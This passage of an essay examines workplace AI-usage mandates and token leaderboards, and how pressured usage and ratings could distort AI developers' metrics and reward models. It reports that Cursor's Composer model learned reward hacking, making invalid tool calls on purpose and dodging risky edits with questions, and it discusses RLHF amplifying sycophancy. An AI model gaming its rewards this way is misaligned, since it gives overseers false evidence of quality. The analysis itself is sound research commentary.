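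A single employee built Meta's best-known leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", named after Anthropic's Claude. The Information revealed it in April, and *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) relays the details. The leaderboard tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Together, the staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Munis puts the top user at 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average for everyone tracked.

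Some employees raised their totals by leaving AI agents running for hours. Engineers at Meta told Gergely, who writes the newsletter *The Pulse*, that people near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that anyone who looked at their prompts could see this. A few competitive people using agents can add as many tokens as a whole department, whereas the padding at MedTech Corp came from thousands of people each adding a few dozen queries.

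The leaderboard disappeared two days after the story. According to its closing notice, this was because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed it without being asked, while Gergely writes that Meta abolished it after a backlash. One long-serving engineer told Gergely he suspected that Meta had wanted the extra use all along, because it would supply records for training its next coding model. That is a guess about motive, but if he is right, the records Meta collected included the throwaway work.

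The Financial Times reported in May that Amazon staff were inflating their token counts with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents that can sort email or release new code. In the opening of the story, which Ars Technica republished as *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), employees describe colleagues automating unnecessary tasks to consume more tokens. Amazon had set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, according to HCAMag's summary of the rest of the story, *Amazon workers are gaming the AI leaderboard. HR built it*. Amazon said token statistics would not count in performance evaluations, but one employee told the Financial Times that managers were looking at them.

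HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* describes Kirorank, an Amazon ranking that scored staff on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Employees created the ranking, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, so a company can have a leaderboard that management never ordered.

Amazon then shut its leaderboard down and announced that it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted to cheating, including one who did so after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the ranking had begun with good intentions but that inflated use had cost Amazon money. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said, in remarks that HR Brew quotes from Business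 Insider.

People who aren't trying to win anything also pad their use. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that he worried about seeming to use too little AI, so he asked it questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features he never meant to work on, and gave it jobs he could have done faster by hand.

At Salesforce, a desktop widget showed developers a minimum expected spend, which at one point was $100 on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Another tool let them look up what any colleague had spent. An engineer there told Gergely that many developers worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. If enough people do this, the average will keep rising even if nobody finds a new use for the tools.

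These accounts are good evidence that padding happened at several large companies, and most come from people who did it or watched it, but they can't show how common it was. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of Meta's 60 trillion tokens were used for throwaway work, so MedTech Corp is still the only one of these companies where outsiders can estimate how much padding there was.

### The retreat from usage targets

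Cost seems to have ended the fashion faster than any concern about data quality. O'Brien reports that by July, companies were finding that their AI bills had risen without a similar rise in productivity. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) had already described Meta, Uber and AT&T capping their employees' use in June. Uber set its cap at $1,500 a month per employee after one of its executives said that AI wasn't producing clear productivity gains for the money, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

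Shopify, an e-commerce company, built a token leaderboard in 2025. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" and stopped encouraging people to compete over the numbers, though it kept them. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, also talks to the biggest spenders about what they are doing, so anyone padding their usage would be embarrassed to explain it.

Amazon went further in October, when it published new guidelines for its engineers. It told them that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, though it still expects AI to be at the centre of software engineering, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports. Under the guidelines, engineers should also recognise when AI doesn't help, Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. Amazon still treats token use and adoption as useful signals but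 warns that turning them into targets may add cost or complexity, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026).

The retreat also makes a developer's logs harder to interpret. A cap can stop an employee from using a model for work she would otherwise have given it, or push her to a cheaper one. If her company dropped a leaderboard and introduced a cap in the same quarter, its token use might fall by half because employees had stopped padding their usage, started rationing it, or both. Neither change would mean that the model had become worse. Developers also had little financial reason to question the earlier growth, since tokenmaxxing increased the revenue of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

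### A target that people met with real work

A number can reflect real change even when an employer demands it. The best evidence for this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code.

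He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Like Gong and colleagues, they relied on staggered timing, in this case differences in when each developer began using Cursor or Claude Code. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that point, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The main analysis covers the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never used either tool, according to the logs.

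Output barely changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. He and colleagues estimated the combined gain at 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. By then, average output across the company had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. AI use may not explain all of that doubling, because output also rose in early 2026 among developers who weren't using the tools.

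The researchers checked whether people had inflated the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers weren't splitting changes into smaller ones. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The count also rose as each person started using the tools, whereas gaming the target should have caused a jump across the company soon after the announcement.

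The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and a productive developer will accumulate more AI-written code by producing more code overall. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average gain from adoption, and one was consistent with no gain. The researchers also had no measure of the extra code's value. They regard the company as close to a best case, since it already favoured AI and paid for unlimited use of the tools.

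A mandated usage figure can rise because the mandate gets people to try an AI tool that turns out to help them. They may need months of practice before it helps much, and the tool may improve in that time. The figure can rise this way without anyone pretending, although it would not have risen as far or as soon without the employer's demand.

The software company's measure was also harder to fake than MedTech Corp's. An employee at MedTech Corp could raise the count by sending a pointless query. At the software company, a pull request counted only after a person or an automated system accepted it, and using more AI did not in itself bring anyone closer to the target. The study is good evidence that employees can meet an output target with real work, but it gives much less reason to trust a count of queries or tokens that an employer has made into a target.

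Even the better measure changed in meaning, because people became less likely to review a pull request before it was merged. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review expanded to cover 84 percent of pull requests. The company rarely had to undo changes, and this did not become more common, but the rate of undone changes wouldn't reveal code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

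Usage at this company also grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Anthropic could see the increased spending in its own sales. If it had used that increase to measure how much more useful Claude had become to the company, it would have greatly overestimated the improvement, even if nobody had padded their usage.

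### What the developer sees

Suppose three employees each send 200 queries in a month. The first is trying an assistant she has never used before and hasn't decided whether she likes it. The second uses it to prepare for client visits. The third pastes in the same question every afternoon because he is short of his quota. The developer's chart shows three active users and 600 queries:

recorded use = trial + useful work + quota-filling

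The developer can't correct for this by subtracting a standard percentage for padding. At MedTech Corp, the share of low-quality queries changed with the quota, even though the assistant and most of the staff stayed the same. The mix of queries also changes over time, because a mandate produces most of its first-time users in the early weeks, useful work may take months to develop, and quota-filling can continue for as long as the rule does.

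When the quota fell at MedTech Corp's branches, use of the assistant dropped by 30 percent, but the work people did with it hardly changed. A developer who saw only the totals could have concluded that customers were losing interest or that a recent update had gone wrong. Engineers might then have spent weeks looking for a fault, or reversed a good update.

The opposite mistake, counting a dissatisfied user as a loyal one, is harder to notice. Without a quota, an employee who finds an assistant useless stops using it. Developers watch for such departures because dissatisfied users often leave without complaining. Under a quota, the same employee keeps sending queries, so she looks like a loyal customer in the developer's usage data until her employer changes the rule.

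## Which workplace data reaches model training

A developer can misread usage figures inflated by employees trying to meet quotas and still train its next model on other data. Several large developers promise not to train on business customers' conversations unless the customer agrees. An employer that tracks its staff's AI use probably has a business plan, since those plans include usage dashboards. If developers keep their promise, most feedback from employees pressured to use AI should never reach a reward model.

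This objection is largely right about ordinary workplace conversations. It is weaker for conversations that an employee rates, and it doesn't cover an AI developer's own employees, because they aren't the developer's customers.

### What business contracts exclude

In the May 2025 version of its business contract, OpenAI promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* gives the same default for ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes a similar commitment for Claude's business plans and API.

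The evidence on Google is weaker. eChai Ventures' guide for company founders, *AI privacy and safety*, lists Google's business assistant, Gemini for Workspace, among the products whose contracts rule out training.

Outsiders can't inspect a training set, so customers have to take much of this on trust. Still, a developer that secretly trained on their conversations would be breaking a contract, and there is no evidence that these companies do so. If a firm has a business plan of this kind, the pointless queries its employees send to meet a quota would normally stay out of training.

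### Conversations that an employee rates

Anthropic makes an exception for explicit feedback. When an employee on a business plan clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Suppose the claims analyst's firm used Claude, and she had 40 conversations in a month and rated one because her manager had asked the team for more feedback. Anthropic could train on that one but not the other 39. The exception therefore lets Anthropic train on the conversations where pressure is most likely to have affected the user's judgement.

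Anthropic removes the user's and customer's identifiers before using the feedback. This protects the analyst's privacy but makes it harder to give less weight to ratings from a firm known to demand enthusiasm. Her employer can turn off the rating buttons for everyone, which would keep both honest complaints and praise given under pressure out of training.

OpenAI's position on ratings from business users is less clear. Its contract lets it use customers' "Feedback" without restriction, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, interprets this right as separate from the no-training default and broader than it. The effect of the clause depends on whether a thumbs-up counts as feedback and whether the conversation attached to it is still protected content. For personal accounts, OpenAI says explicitly that it may train on the whole conversation if someone who has opted out of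 training rates an answer.

Business customers can also choose to share more data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes several options for organisations that use the API. One adds a thumbs-down button to the Playground, a page for trying out models. The button collects only complaints, so it can't add praise given under pressure to the training data, but pressure could still reduce the number of complaints.

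Another option, which isn't available to Enterprise customers, lets an organisation share its inputs and outputs with OpenAI. Some organisations that choose it receive free tokens, up to 1 million a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. Only an owner of the organisation's account can turn sharing on, not the employees whose queries it covers. If a company built an internal assistant on the API, set a quota for its use and shared the traffic, queries that employees made only to meet the quota would go to OpenAI with the rest. OpenAI says it uses shared data to measure model quality and to inform future training. Anthropic has a comparable arrangement, the Development Partner Program, for business customers who agree to let it train on their data.

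### GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's employees

A developer's own staff have no customer contract to keep their work out of training. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, built the first models for its coding assistant, also called Copilot, from public code and hand-made samples. In March 2026, GitHub disclosed that over the past year it had also been training on Microsoft employees' interactions with the assistant, and would add its own employees' interactions.

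GitHub said that training on Microsoft employees' data had improved the models and cited higher acceptance rates in several languages, without giving figures. The acceptance rate is the share of Copilot's suggestions that users accept. An engineer who wants to look like a keen AI user can accept a suggestion and rewrite it a minute later. If many of these employees did this, their data would have trained the models to write code that people accept but don't keep.

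There is no direct evidence that workplace pressure to use AI affected Copilot's training. GitHub doesn't say whether the employees whose data it used had to use Copilot. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that he padded his AI use, but his account is evidence of pressure on one person and doesn't show that a mandate covered those employees.

GitHub also doesn't say whose acceptance rates rose. If outside customers who could freely reject suggestions began accepting more of them, the employees' data probably taught the models something useful. If the increase was among Microsoft's engineers, pressure to use AI could have affected both the training data and the test. Even if that pressure was constant and raised acceptance of the old and new models alike, the new model could still have done better with those engineers by learning which suggestions they accept under pressure.

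GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24 it would train on interactions from its individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless the user opted out. The data includes prompts, accepted or edited suggestions, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub excludes its Business and Enterprise plans. It also excludes work in repositories (stores of code) that belong to enterprise customers, even if the employee has a personal plan.

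Some employers worry about personal accounts anyway. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use a personal Copilot plan on institutional code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. The rule shows that the university considers such use plausible, but it doesn't show how often staff do it.

People who use a personal account for work are also less likely to be under pressure to use AI. An employee who uses her own ChatGPT account to hide AI use from her colleagues gets no credit for it from her manager, so she has little reason to send pointless queries or false praise. Feedback given under pressure is more likely to come from a small firm that tells its staff to use AI but doesn't buy them a business plan. The developer could train on those employees' conversations under its terms for individuals, and might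 not be able to tell that an employer was involved.

### Meta's recordings of its staff

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots. The company wanted to use this data to train AI agents to operate a computer, including small tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu. An internal memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) told employees they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work".

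When a Meta employee asked about opting out of the recordings, Andrew Bosworth, the company's technology chief, replied that there was no opt-out on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta said it would not use the recordings in performance reviews. That same week, it confirmed that it would lay off a tenth of its workforce, about 8,000 people.

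More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the programme. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions (Allwork.Space, *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash*, 2026). Later that month, a Meta engineer found that people across the company could see the recorded data. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) lists private conversations, "full prompts" and performance data among the affected records. Meta then suspended the programme.

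Meta's programme to turn employee activity into AI data was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned, but it has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

These recordings are demonstrations rather than ratings, so pressure would affect them differently. A model could learn to open a dropdown menu equally well from a reluctant employee or an enthusiastic one, since both do it in much the same way. Pressure has more effect on what people choose to do. The recordings began while Meta was making AI adoption part of performance reviews, so they may contain prompts that employees wrote only to raise their usage. A model trained to imitate the recordings could learn to start needless tasks. This is speculative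 because Meta has not said what it did with the data.

Letting people opt out would make the recordings more voluntary but less representative. The heise article *After protests* reports that the exemptions covered employees who handle sensitive content. It also reports that some staff had already repeatedly ignored the consent prompt or found ways to disable the software. The remaining recordings would include less of the sensitive work and fewer of the people who objected to being recorded.

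### Why workers might keep their knowledge out of the data

Meta's employees mostly resisted openly. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) analyses quieter resistance, in which a worker does her job well but leaves an AI system little to learn from. She might deal with an awkward customer in an unrecorded phone call, or leave an unusual case unlabelled.

In their model, a firm's AI system learns a job from a worker and then replaces her. She can cooperate with the training, obstruct it while producing as much as before, or do no work. If she cooperates, she loses her job once the system has learned enough, but if she obstructs the training, she loses it only if the firm catches her.

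Suppose her wage is w, the effort of working costs her c, and she discounts future income at rate r. If training finishes at an average rate m and the firm catches obstruction at an average rate d, the job is worth the following to her:

cooperating: (w − c) / (r + m)

obstructing: (w − c) / (r + d)

She earns the same wage and works equally hard in both cases, so she prefers whichever option lets her keep the job longer. If the system would take a year on average to learn her work, and the firm would take two years to catch her obstructing, she obstructs. To prevent this, the firm has to slow the training down or detect obstruction sooner.

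Shirking also becomes more tempting. A worker who does nothing teaches the system nothing, so she can keep her job until the firm catches her. The threat of dismissal matters less to her because working hard would end her job anyway. To keep her working, the firm has to make the job more valuable to her, and in the model she ends up better off than without AI.

Gans and Landry propose that the firm pay the worker a bonus when training is complete. If the bonus is large enough to compensate her for losing the job, she no longer has a reason to obstruct it. But she may not believe the promise, because once the system works, the firm can save money by denying that her cooperation completed it.

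This argument is theoretical and assumes the worker knows that the system will take her job. But Gans and Landry cite a survey by Cullen, Li and Li in which 91 percent of full-time US workers named at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records about their work. Common answers were talking off the record and writing less detailed documentation. The survey shows that most workers know how to withhold information, but not how many do it.

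An employee who is required to use AI but also fears being replaced by it has a reason to send it plenty of easy queries, rate the answers highly and handle the difficult cases without it. Her employer would see an enthusiastic user, but a developer training on her data would get few examples of the difficult work, where it needs them most.

### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Pressured use would reach a model fastest where the developer trains continuously on what users do. Cursor's developer does this with Composer, its coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

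1. The company serves a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, to Cursor's users.
2. It records how they respond to the model's work, across billions of tokens of interactions.
3. It turns those responses into scores, called rewards.
4. It uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
5. It tests the new version on a set of coding tasks to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.
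6. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The speed matters because each update works best with responses from the model version that the company is updating, and those responses soon go out of date. Even fresh responses give a noisy signal, so each round needs a lot of data.

The company A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. The model's edits remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less often. The model also responded 10.3 percent faster.

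Composer also learned to increase its rewards without doing better work. It often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and the company originally threw out any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a bad score. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

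In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits started to fall, and the company noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users "trying to get things done" are less forgiving than a benchmark. A quota weakens this protection, because someone who asks for a prototype only to raise her usage has little reason to complain if it is bad.

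Workplace pressure could distort Cursor's signals in either direction. A developer who needs to show a certain amount of AI-written code might keep an edit she would otherwise have replaced, which would make it look successful. Code in an abandoned prototype might also survive only because nobody opens it again. But if the developer deletes the prototype once it has served its purpose, good edits would count as failures.

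Dissatisfied follow-ups would probably become rarer, because someone who doesn't read an answer won't object to it. An employee competing on token use could have the opposite effect by asking for repeated revisions, which might look like dissatisfaction even if the first answer was fine. The speed measurement should be unaffected, since it depends on the software and not on anyone's opinion.

The tests before each release would catch a model that had become clearly worse at coding, but they would be less likely to catch one that had become slightly better at pleasing people who don't check its work. If a company held a week-long contest to see who used AI the most, Cursor could release more than 30 versions of Composer during the contest. One company's contest would have little influence on a model trained on everyone's data, but it would matter more if Cursor tailored a model to that company,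 an idea Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring.

It is unclear how much of this workplace data is used to train Composer. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they train on data from business accounts. Many of Cursor's users are at large companies, and Platformer cites a Fortune report that 67 percent of the Fortune 500 use Cursor's technology. If Cursor excludes business accounts, most of the use under workplace pressure at those companies would stay out of Composer's training.

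### Decisions that don't involve training

Feedback that never enters training can still influence which model people get. A developer may A/B test two versions, release the one with the higher satisfaction rate, and build the next version on it. If the test includes employees who are pressured to use AI, their ratings can affect which version is released, even if the developer has promised not to train on their conversations.

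Microsoft's engineers also use feedback on the office version of Copilot to decide which faults to fix first. The analyst gave a thumbs-up to the summary that left out the deadline, so her rating gives them no reason to investigate missing deadlines. If her colleagues do the same, the engineers may leave the fault unfixed because other faults appear to bother customers more.

Developers can use activity counts more easily than conversations. OpenAI's commitment covers customers' content, and a count of active users doesn't include what those users wrote. ConductAtlas quotes a Google Cloud clause under which Google evaluates "Service Data" to improve how its cloud services perform. If employees open a feature every week to meet a target, a developer may keep investing in it without having read any of their prompts.

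OpenAI also surveys employees in its business customers' ChatGPT workspaces 120 and 240 days after a workspace opens. According to OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in Admin Console*, the surveys ask employees how many hours a week ChatGPT saves them and whether it has improved their work. The employer's dashboard shows only combined results, but the employer can export the answers with names and email addresses if a workspace setting allows it. An employee who doesn't know about the setting may reasonably assume her manager could read her answer.

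In the table below, a route is "documented" if a company has said it uses workplace data this way, and "possible" if the company's terms or public statements allow for such use. Neither label means the data is known to contain feedback given under pressure.

| Route | Status | Main uncertainty or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees' use of GitHub Copilot, into training | Documented | Whether those employees were under a mandate |
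| Rated conversations on Claude business plans, into training | Possible | Employers can turn ratings off |
| Ratings on OpenAI business plans, into training | Possible | What the contract counts as feedback |
| API data that customers share with OpenAI, into training | Possible | How many customers share it |
| Work on personal ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot accounts, into training | Possible | How much of it an employer demanded |
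| Business accounts on Cursor, into training | Possible | Whether the training loop includes them |
| Meta's recordings of employees, into training | Possible | Whether Meta used them before suspending collection |
| Unrated conversations on OpenAI and Anthropic business plans, into training | Excluded by policy | Customers can opt in |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise, into training | Excluded by policy | Microsoft's and GitHub's own staff are a separate case |
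| Gemini for Workspace, into training | Excluded by policy | Evidence comes from a third-party guide |
| Feedback on Microsoft's office Copilot, into decisions about repairs | Documented | How much influence ratings have |
| Business usage figures, into product and release decisions | Possible | Whether developers separate required use from voluntary use |

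## What pressured ratings do to a reward model

The harm that pressured ratings do in training depends partly on how many there are, but more on which answers they favour. If pressure raises every answer's rating equally, the developer can still see which answer people prefer, but if it raises some ratings more than others, a worse answer can be rated above a better one.

### Equal pressure on every answer

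Suppose a developer is choosing between two styles of email summary. Style A lists every decision and deadline in the thread, while style B reads more smoothly but sometimes omits a deadline. In this invented example, if everyone rated honestly, 70 percent of users would give A a thumbs-up and 50 percent would give B one. These percentages are the true approval rates, p.

Now suppose some of the users work under a mandate. The pressure rate, q, is the share of ratings that would be positive whatever the quality of the output. The other ratings are honest, so the developer sees:

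observed approval = q + (1 − q)p

If q is 0.4, A's observed approval is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.70, or 82 percent, and B's is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.50, or 70 percent. A's lead shrinks from 20 points to 12.

Smaller gaps take more ratings to detect. The developer would need about 90 honest ratings of each style to meet the usual statistical standards, which are a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real difference. With pressured ratings, it would need about 195 of each, or 2.2 times as many. The developer of a popular chatbot might collect the extra ratings in minutes, but the developer of a specialised tool for insurance claims could need months.

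Inflated approval rates can mislead the developer even when they rank the styles correctly. If the developer releases any feature with at least 65 percent approval, style B qualifies even though half its users actually dislike it.

The formula also assumes a pressured worker would praise anything. In Kuran's model, people stop voicing mild complaints before serious ones, so q should be lower for an answer with a disastrous mistake than for a mediocre one. Ratings would then still reveal disastrous mistakes, but they would hardly distinguish mediocre answers from good ones.

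### Pressure that favours one answer

Smooth summaries (style B) are the kind people forward to their managers, and a worker who has just forwarded one has a reason not to mark it as bad. She doesn't have that reason with a plain list (style A) that she keeps for herself, because nobody above her will see it. If only style B attracts pressure, A's approval stays at 70 percent, while B's rises to 60 percent when q is 0.2 and to 70 percent when q is 0.4. At higher values of q, B's approval is higher than A's.

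In general, pressure on B alone puts it ahead of A when:

q > (pA − pB) / (1 − pB)

The fraction divides A's honest lead by the share of B's users who would honestly give B a thumbs-down, the only ratings that pressure can change. If B's true approval were 68 percent instead of 50, the threshold would fall from 40 percent to about 6 percent. Two successive versions of a model may well be that close. Choosing the slightly worse version once does little harm, but a developer makes many such choices, and pressure could push a lot of them the same way.

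If both styles attract pressure, the observed share of thumbs-downs for each is (1 − q)(1 − p). With q at 0.4, style A's thumbs-downs fall from 30 percent to 18. For style B to rate better than A, its thumbs-downs would have to fall from 50 percent to below 18, which takes a pressure rate above 0.64. A strict mandate therefore reverses the order only if it affects the two styles differently.

No published study appears to have measured q for any kind of output, so the possible causes of uneven pressure are conjecture. Some outputs may be more visible to managers than others. A token leaderboard may give people a reason to be pleased with an agent that runs for hours. Employers might also single out certain tasks, such as writing code, as ones where AI should help. Pressure could even favour the better answer. If managers check summaries against the original emails, workers would have more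 reason to praise the style that gets the deadlines right.

A/B tests solve only part of this problem. They assign users to versions at random, so each version should get a similar mix of people from strict and relaxed employers. But if one version writes the sort of text that people show their managers, users will still be under more pressure when they rate it.

### Choices between two answers

To fit a reward model to choices between two answers, many developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that:

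P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

People choose A half the time when the rewards are equal and 73 percent of the time when A's reward is higher by 1.

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so one kind of pressure has no effect on a worker's choice between two answers. A worker who wants to seem keen on AI in general might add the same bonus, c, to both answers. The difference is then (rA + c) − (rB + c), which equals rA − rB. She can't show enthusiasm for AI by choosing one AI answer over another, so choices are more reliable evidence than thumbs-ups where pressure takes this form.

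A worker who has to submit a certain number of comparisons may click without reading. If 40 percent of choices are coin tosses, an honest preference of 75 percent for the better answer appears as 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 50, or 65 percent. The difference in reward shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62, but the better answer still gets the higher reward. If hurried workers always click on the left-hand answer, their clicks have the same effect as coin tosses as long as the developer randomly chooses which answer appears on the left.

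Loyalty to the employer's chosen tool doesn't cancel out when staff compare two tools. Suppose a firm asks its staff to compare the assistant it bought with a rival, and they honestly prefer the firm's assistant 40 percent of the time. If a fifth of the choices go to the firm's assistant regardless of quality, it wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40, or 52 percent. The two would tie if about 17 percent of choices were made that way.

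In tests inside a single product, both answers usually come from the same vendor, so loyalty to the vendor gives workers no reason to prefer either one. Loyalty could still affect their choices if they recognised one answer's style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, and found that they gave systematically higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The researchers weren't studying loyalty, but their result suggests that if workers consistently chose their employer's tool, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to score that tool's style highly, including in answers no employee had seen.

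### Why more ratings don't help

Suppose again that only style B attracts pressure, with q at 0.5, so its observed approval is 75 percent and A's is 70 percent. With 100 ratings of each, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, and a careful developer would say it couldn't tell which style was better. With 10,000 ratings of each, the margin falls to about 1.2 points, and the developer would confidently but wrongly conclude that B was better.

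Reward models cope much better with disagreement that has no common direction. In an experiment at Meta, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on a randomly chosen judgement from each pair. On test pairs with unanimous verdicts, the two models were 70.9 and 71.0 percent accurate, compared with 66.8 percent before training. The researchers were studying how engaging the answers were, and they warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. The result also doesn't cover a bias that all three annotators share.

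In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that paid annotators who label data under sustained strain, for example after long exposure to accounts of abuse, may start to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They haven't measured this effect. The paper sets out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking answers.

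Their arithmetic applies to any influence that pushes many raters the same way, including an employer. If a fraction f of judgements come from people under that influence, and it raises their chance of choosing a certain answer by δ, then:

observed preference = honest preference + f × δ

In one of their illustrations, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting ten times as many judgements from the same mix of people doesn't reduce this 3-point shift. The raters don't need to coordinate. A thousand workers at unrelated firms, each rating a little too kindly to please a different boss, would produce the same shift.

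Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat correlation between raters as a separate problem. People who share a workplace tend to answer alike, so each extra person adds less information. The effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't increase the average bias, but a developer who treats all thousand as independent will be far too confident in its estimate. Staff under the same mandate could form such groups. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among the annotators who rank answers for RLHF.

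### From a biased reward to a different model

A shift from 50 to 53 percent changes the Bradley-Terry difference in reward by about 0.12. That seems small, but the developer then trains the language model to seek high rewards. Training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and the result depends on how strong the penalty is. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer, relative to the other one, by:

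e^(Δr / λ)

Here Δr is the change in the reward difference and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose pressured ratings give smooth but incomplete summaries an advantage of 0.12 over otherwise equal alternatives. The odds of such a summary rise by 13 percent if λ is 1, and more than triple if λ is 0.1. If a tenth of the model's summaries were like this to begin with, the weaker penalty would let their share grow to about 27 percent. Real training only approximates this ideal, so the actual increase could be smaller or larger.

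*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the paper's first theorem covers any trait of an answer that can be scored. Training makes a trait more common when, among the answers the model already gives, those with the trait tend to earn higher rewards. This comparison gives extra weight to the highest rewards, and the weight grows as the developer trains harder. A few answers with extremely high rewards can therefore make a trait more common, even if answers with the trait score worse on average.

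Training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never shows a trait, or almost always does. Pressured ratings would therefore do the most damage by amplifying habits that a model shows some of the time, such as leaving out an awkward detail.

Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model can favour correction even when annotators favour agreement in most pairs, provided they reject a few of the agreeing answers almost unanimously. A similar effect could limit the damage from workplace pressure. If pressure suppresses mild complaints but not serious ones, as Kuran's model implies, the few strong rejections that remain would shift the reward back towards quality.

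Shapira and colleagues also tested their theory. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where the agreeing answers had scored higher and rarer on the others.

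This is good evidence that the direction of a reward's bias predicts how optimisation changes a model's answers, but it comes from selecting among finished answers, not from retraining a model. The researchers also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before, which fits the theory but could have other causes. Neither test used ratings from people under workplace pressure.

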